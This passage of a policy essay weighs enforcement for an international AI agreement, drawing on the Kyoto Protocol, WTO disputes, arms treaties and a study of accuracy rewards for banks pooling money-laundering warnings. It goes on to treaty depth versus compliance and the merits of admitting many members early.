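Members could increase the penalty for expulsion by requiring a deposit. Suppose each member pays 0.6 to a neutral body, which keeps the money if it expels the member for cheating. At 60 per cent coverage, a cheat risks losing 0.48 + 0.6 = 1.08, which is just enough to deter cheating. This might work for companies, but rival states would have trouble agreeing on who should hold the money, and a government may care much less about losing it than about getting ahead in AI.

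The Kyoto Protocol shows how a formal penalty can fail to deter violations. Barrett explains that a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limit for that period required the country's consent, so it could insist on a generous one. Other members could suspend its right to trade emission permits, but if it was a large seller, this would raise the price for buyers, who might refuse to support the suspension.

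World Trade Organization rules worked better in a dispute over American steel tariffs because they let the injured party retaliate. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, and the United States dropped its own tariffs in 2003 before the European ones took effect. Members of an AI agreement could similarly stop recognising the certificates of a country that broke the rules. The threat would be more believable against a country with a small market than against the United States or China, because the members' own developers want to keep their customers there.

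### Why members under-report

Inspectors can count chips, but an incident database depends on what developers choose to report. Ni, Zheng and Birge's *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* studies a similar problem among banks that pool warnings about money laundering. Each bank sees only part of a chain of payments, so banks can detect more together. But a bank that reports its suspicions honestly may trigger investigations that it must pay for, and may reveal something about its business to competitors. It may also lose customers who dislike delays and frozen accounts to a less vigilant bank. Since every bank benefits when one of them exposes a criminal, each has a reason to understate what it knows and rely on the others.

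The proposed remedy is to reward accuracy. Each bank reports the probability that a payment is criminal. Once it is known whether the payment was criminal, the bank earns a credit equal to the value at stake times 1 minus the square of its error. Suppose a bank thinks the probability is 0.7 and the value at stake is 1. It expects a credit of 0.79 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.77 if it reports 0.56. Misreporting by an amount d lowers the expected credit by d² times the value at stake, so a bank expects the most credit when it reports honestly. Banks with more credit get lower regulatory penalties or earlier access to the shared detection model.

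This gives banks little reason to avoid small distortions. In the paper's example, a bank has three suspicious payments with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and reports each probability at four fifths of its true value. Its expected credit falls by 2.5 per cent, from 2.39 to 2.33 (the paper misprints this as 2.357). If lowering a report by d also saved the bank 0.2d in investigation costs, it would do best to lower every report by 0.1. If credits were ten times as large, the best reduction would be 0.01.

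The rule must also cover false alarms. If banks earned credit only on payments that turned out to be criminal, each would do best to report every payment as certainly criminal.

Ni and colleagues simulated several arrangements for seven markets, using artificial payment data. The table gives welfare as a share of the best attainable.

| Arrangement | Markets sharing | Welfare | Criminal payments missed |
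|---|---|---|---|
| Separate action | 0 | 53.7% | 21.9% |
| Compulsory sharing without rewards | 7 | 56.4% | 21.4% |
| Voluntary sharing without rewards | 5 | 61.8% | 20.7% |
| Sharing with rewards, United States and China only | 2 | 74.1% | 14.2% |
| Sharing with rewards, all markets | 7 | 87.3% | 10.4% |

Compulsory sharing is barely better than separate action and worse than letting two of the seven markets stay out. Rewards make a much larger difference. The paper also argues that unrewarded sharing can leave everyone worse off than separate action if competition is intense enough. That result assumes competition makes the reports almost worthless, which does not happen in the simulation. Since the payments are artificial and the welfare figures come from a model, the ranking of the arrangements is more useful than the exact percentages.

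The motives for under-reporting also apply to AI developers, but the remedy may not. The remedy relies on the truth coming out whatever a bank reports, for example through an audit or a police investigation. A failure inside an AI company may never come out unless the company reports it, so the company may lose no credit if it stays silent. The model also assumes that investigations depend on everyone's pooled warnings, so one bank's honesty barely affects its own costs. But a developer that reports a dangerous failure would probably be investigated itself. The model further assumes that no bank dominates the pool, whereas a handful of developers would supply most of the reports on frontier AI.

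Rewards for accuracy should work better when outsiders can check the answer. For instance, developers could forecast whether independent testers will get past a public model's safeguards within three months. For failures that only the developer can see, members would need whistleblowers or inspections of internal records. Members should also punish a company much less for a failure it reports than for one it hides, because a heavy fine for every reported failure would discourage reporting.

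### Easy rules and high compliance

Members may follow the rules because they require very little. Barrett warns that stronger penalties can lead countries that fear punishment to weaken their obligations. A club could then have excellent compliance without making anyone safer.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this objection to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties even though punishment is rare. The paper compares treaties to the music a school orchestra plays. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

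One way to judge a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose ten AI developers each run three safety tests before releasing a model. A rule that requires three tests gets full compliance and changes nothing. If a rule requires six tests and seven developers obey while the others still run three, compliance is only 70 per cent, but the developers run 21 more tests in total.

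Deeper treaties generally need stronger enforcement. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish a breach by suspending the treaty. A suspension of two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Larger cuts need longer suspensions because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of ending the treaty permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

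They find some support for this in history. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it easier to retaliate against violations. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was an ambitious arms agreement with little enforcement, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan secretly committed larger violations.

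Some scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argue that most violations are not calculated cheating. They blame vague rules, governments that lack the means to comply, and economic or social changes that nobody could control. They also object that sanctions mostly work against weak countries. Their account is a good argument for helping a country whose regulator has nobody able to test an advanced model, since a fine would not give it that ability. The argument is less persuasive for a leading developer that knows the rules and has plenty of staff.

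Some demanding treaties have also succeeded without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that arms agreements near the end of the Cold War made deep cuts, but they question how much the agreements mattered, because the Soviet system that built the weapons was disappearing. This objection is less convincing for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while that system was still in place. They then destroyed 2,692 missiles under on-site inspection. Still, each side could have kept its own missiles if the other had cheated, which is an informal kind of enforcement.

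High compliance is poor evidence that an agreement can work without penalties, though some deep agreements may work with only inspections and the threat of responding in kind. Similarly, AI companies' compliance with a voluntary code means little until someone has compared it with what they were doing before.

### Admitting many members early

Downs and colleagues suggest that a group might achieve more by admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules. They ask whether governments must choose between solving a problem and building a wide community, and answer, "We do not know." Two years later, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, they were more confident that groups that start small tend to develop deeper cooperation.

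Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that this conclusion depends on giving every member the same rule. His example has eleven states that prefer different levels of pollution. To add numbers, suppose that without an agreement they would emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 11 units, or 66 in total. If all join and set one ceiling by majority vote, it is 6, the level the middle state prefers. If only the five cleanest join, the ceiling is 3. The smaller group has the stricter rule, but it reduces total emissions only to 63. The full group would reduce them to 51 if the outvoted states stayed and complied.

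The trade-off disappears in Gilligan's own model, where each member can have a different limit. A state that accepts only a small cut adds to the total without weakening other members' obligations. He points out that the 1947 trade agreement began with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the world's market economies, and soon included India, which was highly protectionist. The Montreal Protocol covered 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption when it took effect in 1989, and it set different limits for different countries.

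This is a good argument for admitting many states early to the parts of an AI agreement where obligations can differ, as in Iverson's two-tier club. A shared certificate is different, because buyers need to know that it means the same thing everywhere. If new members insist on an easier test as a condition of joining, the certificate becomes less informative for everyone.

Gilligan's reply is about how much members agree to do, but setting different limits for different members will not stop one from accepting a strict limit and secretly ignoring it. In the money-laundering simulation, two markets with rewards for accuracy did better than five or seven without them, so adding members is a poor substitute for keeping them honest. Early members also help to decide how strict the inspections will be, and a state that plans to cheat will argue for weak ones. The founders would therefore do well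 to settle inspections and penalties before opening the agreement widely. They would also do well to withhold anything a cheat could misuse, such as details of security weaknesses, until the inspections have been shown to work.
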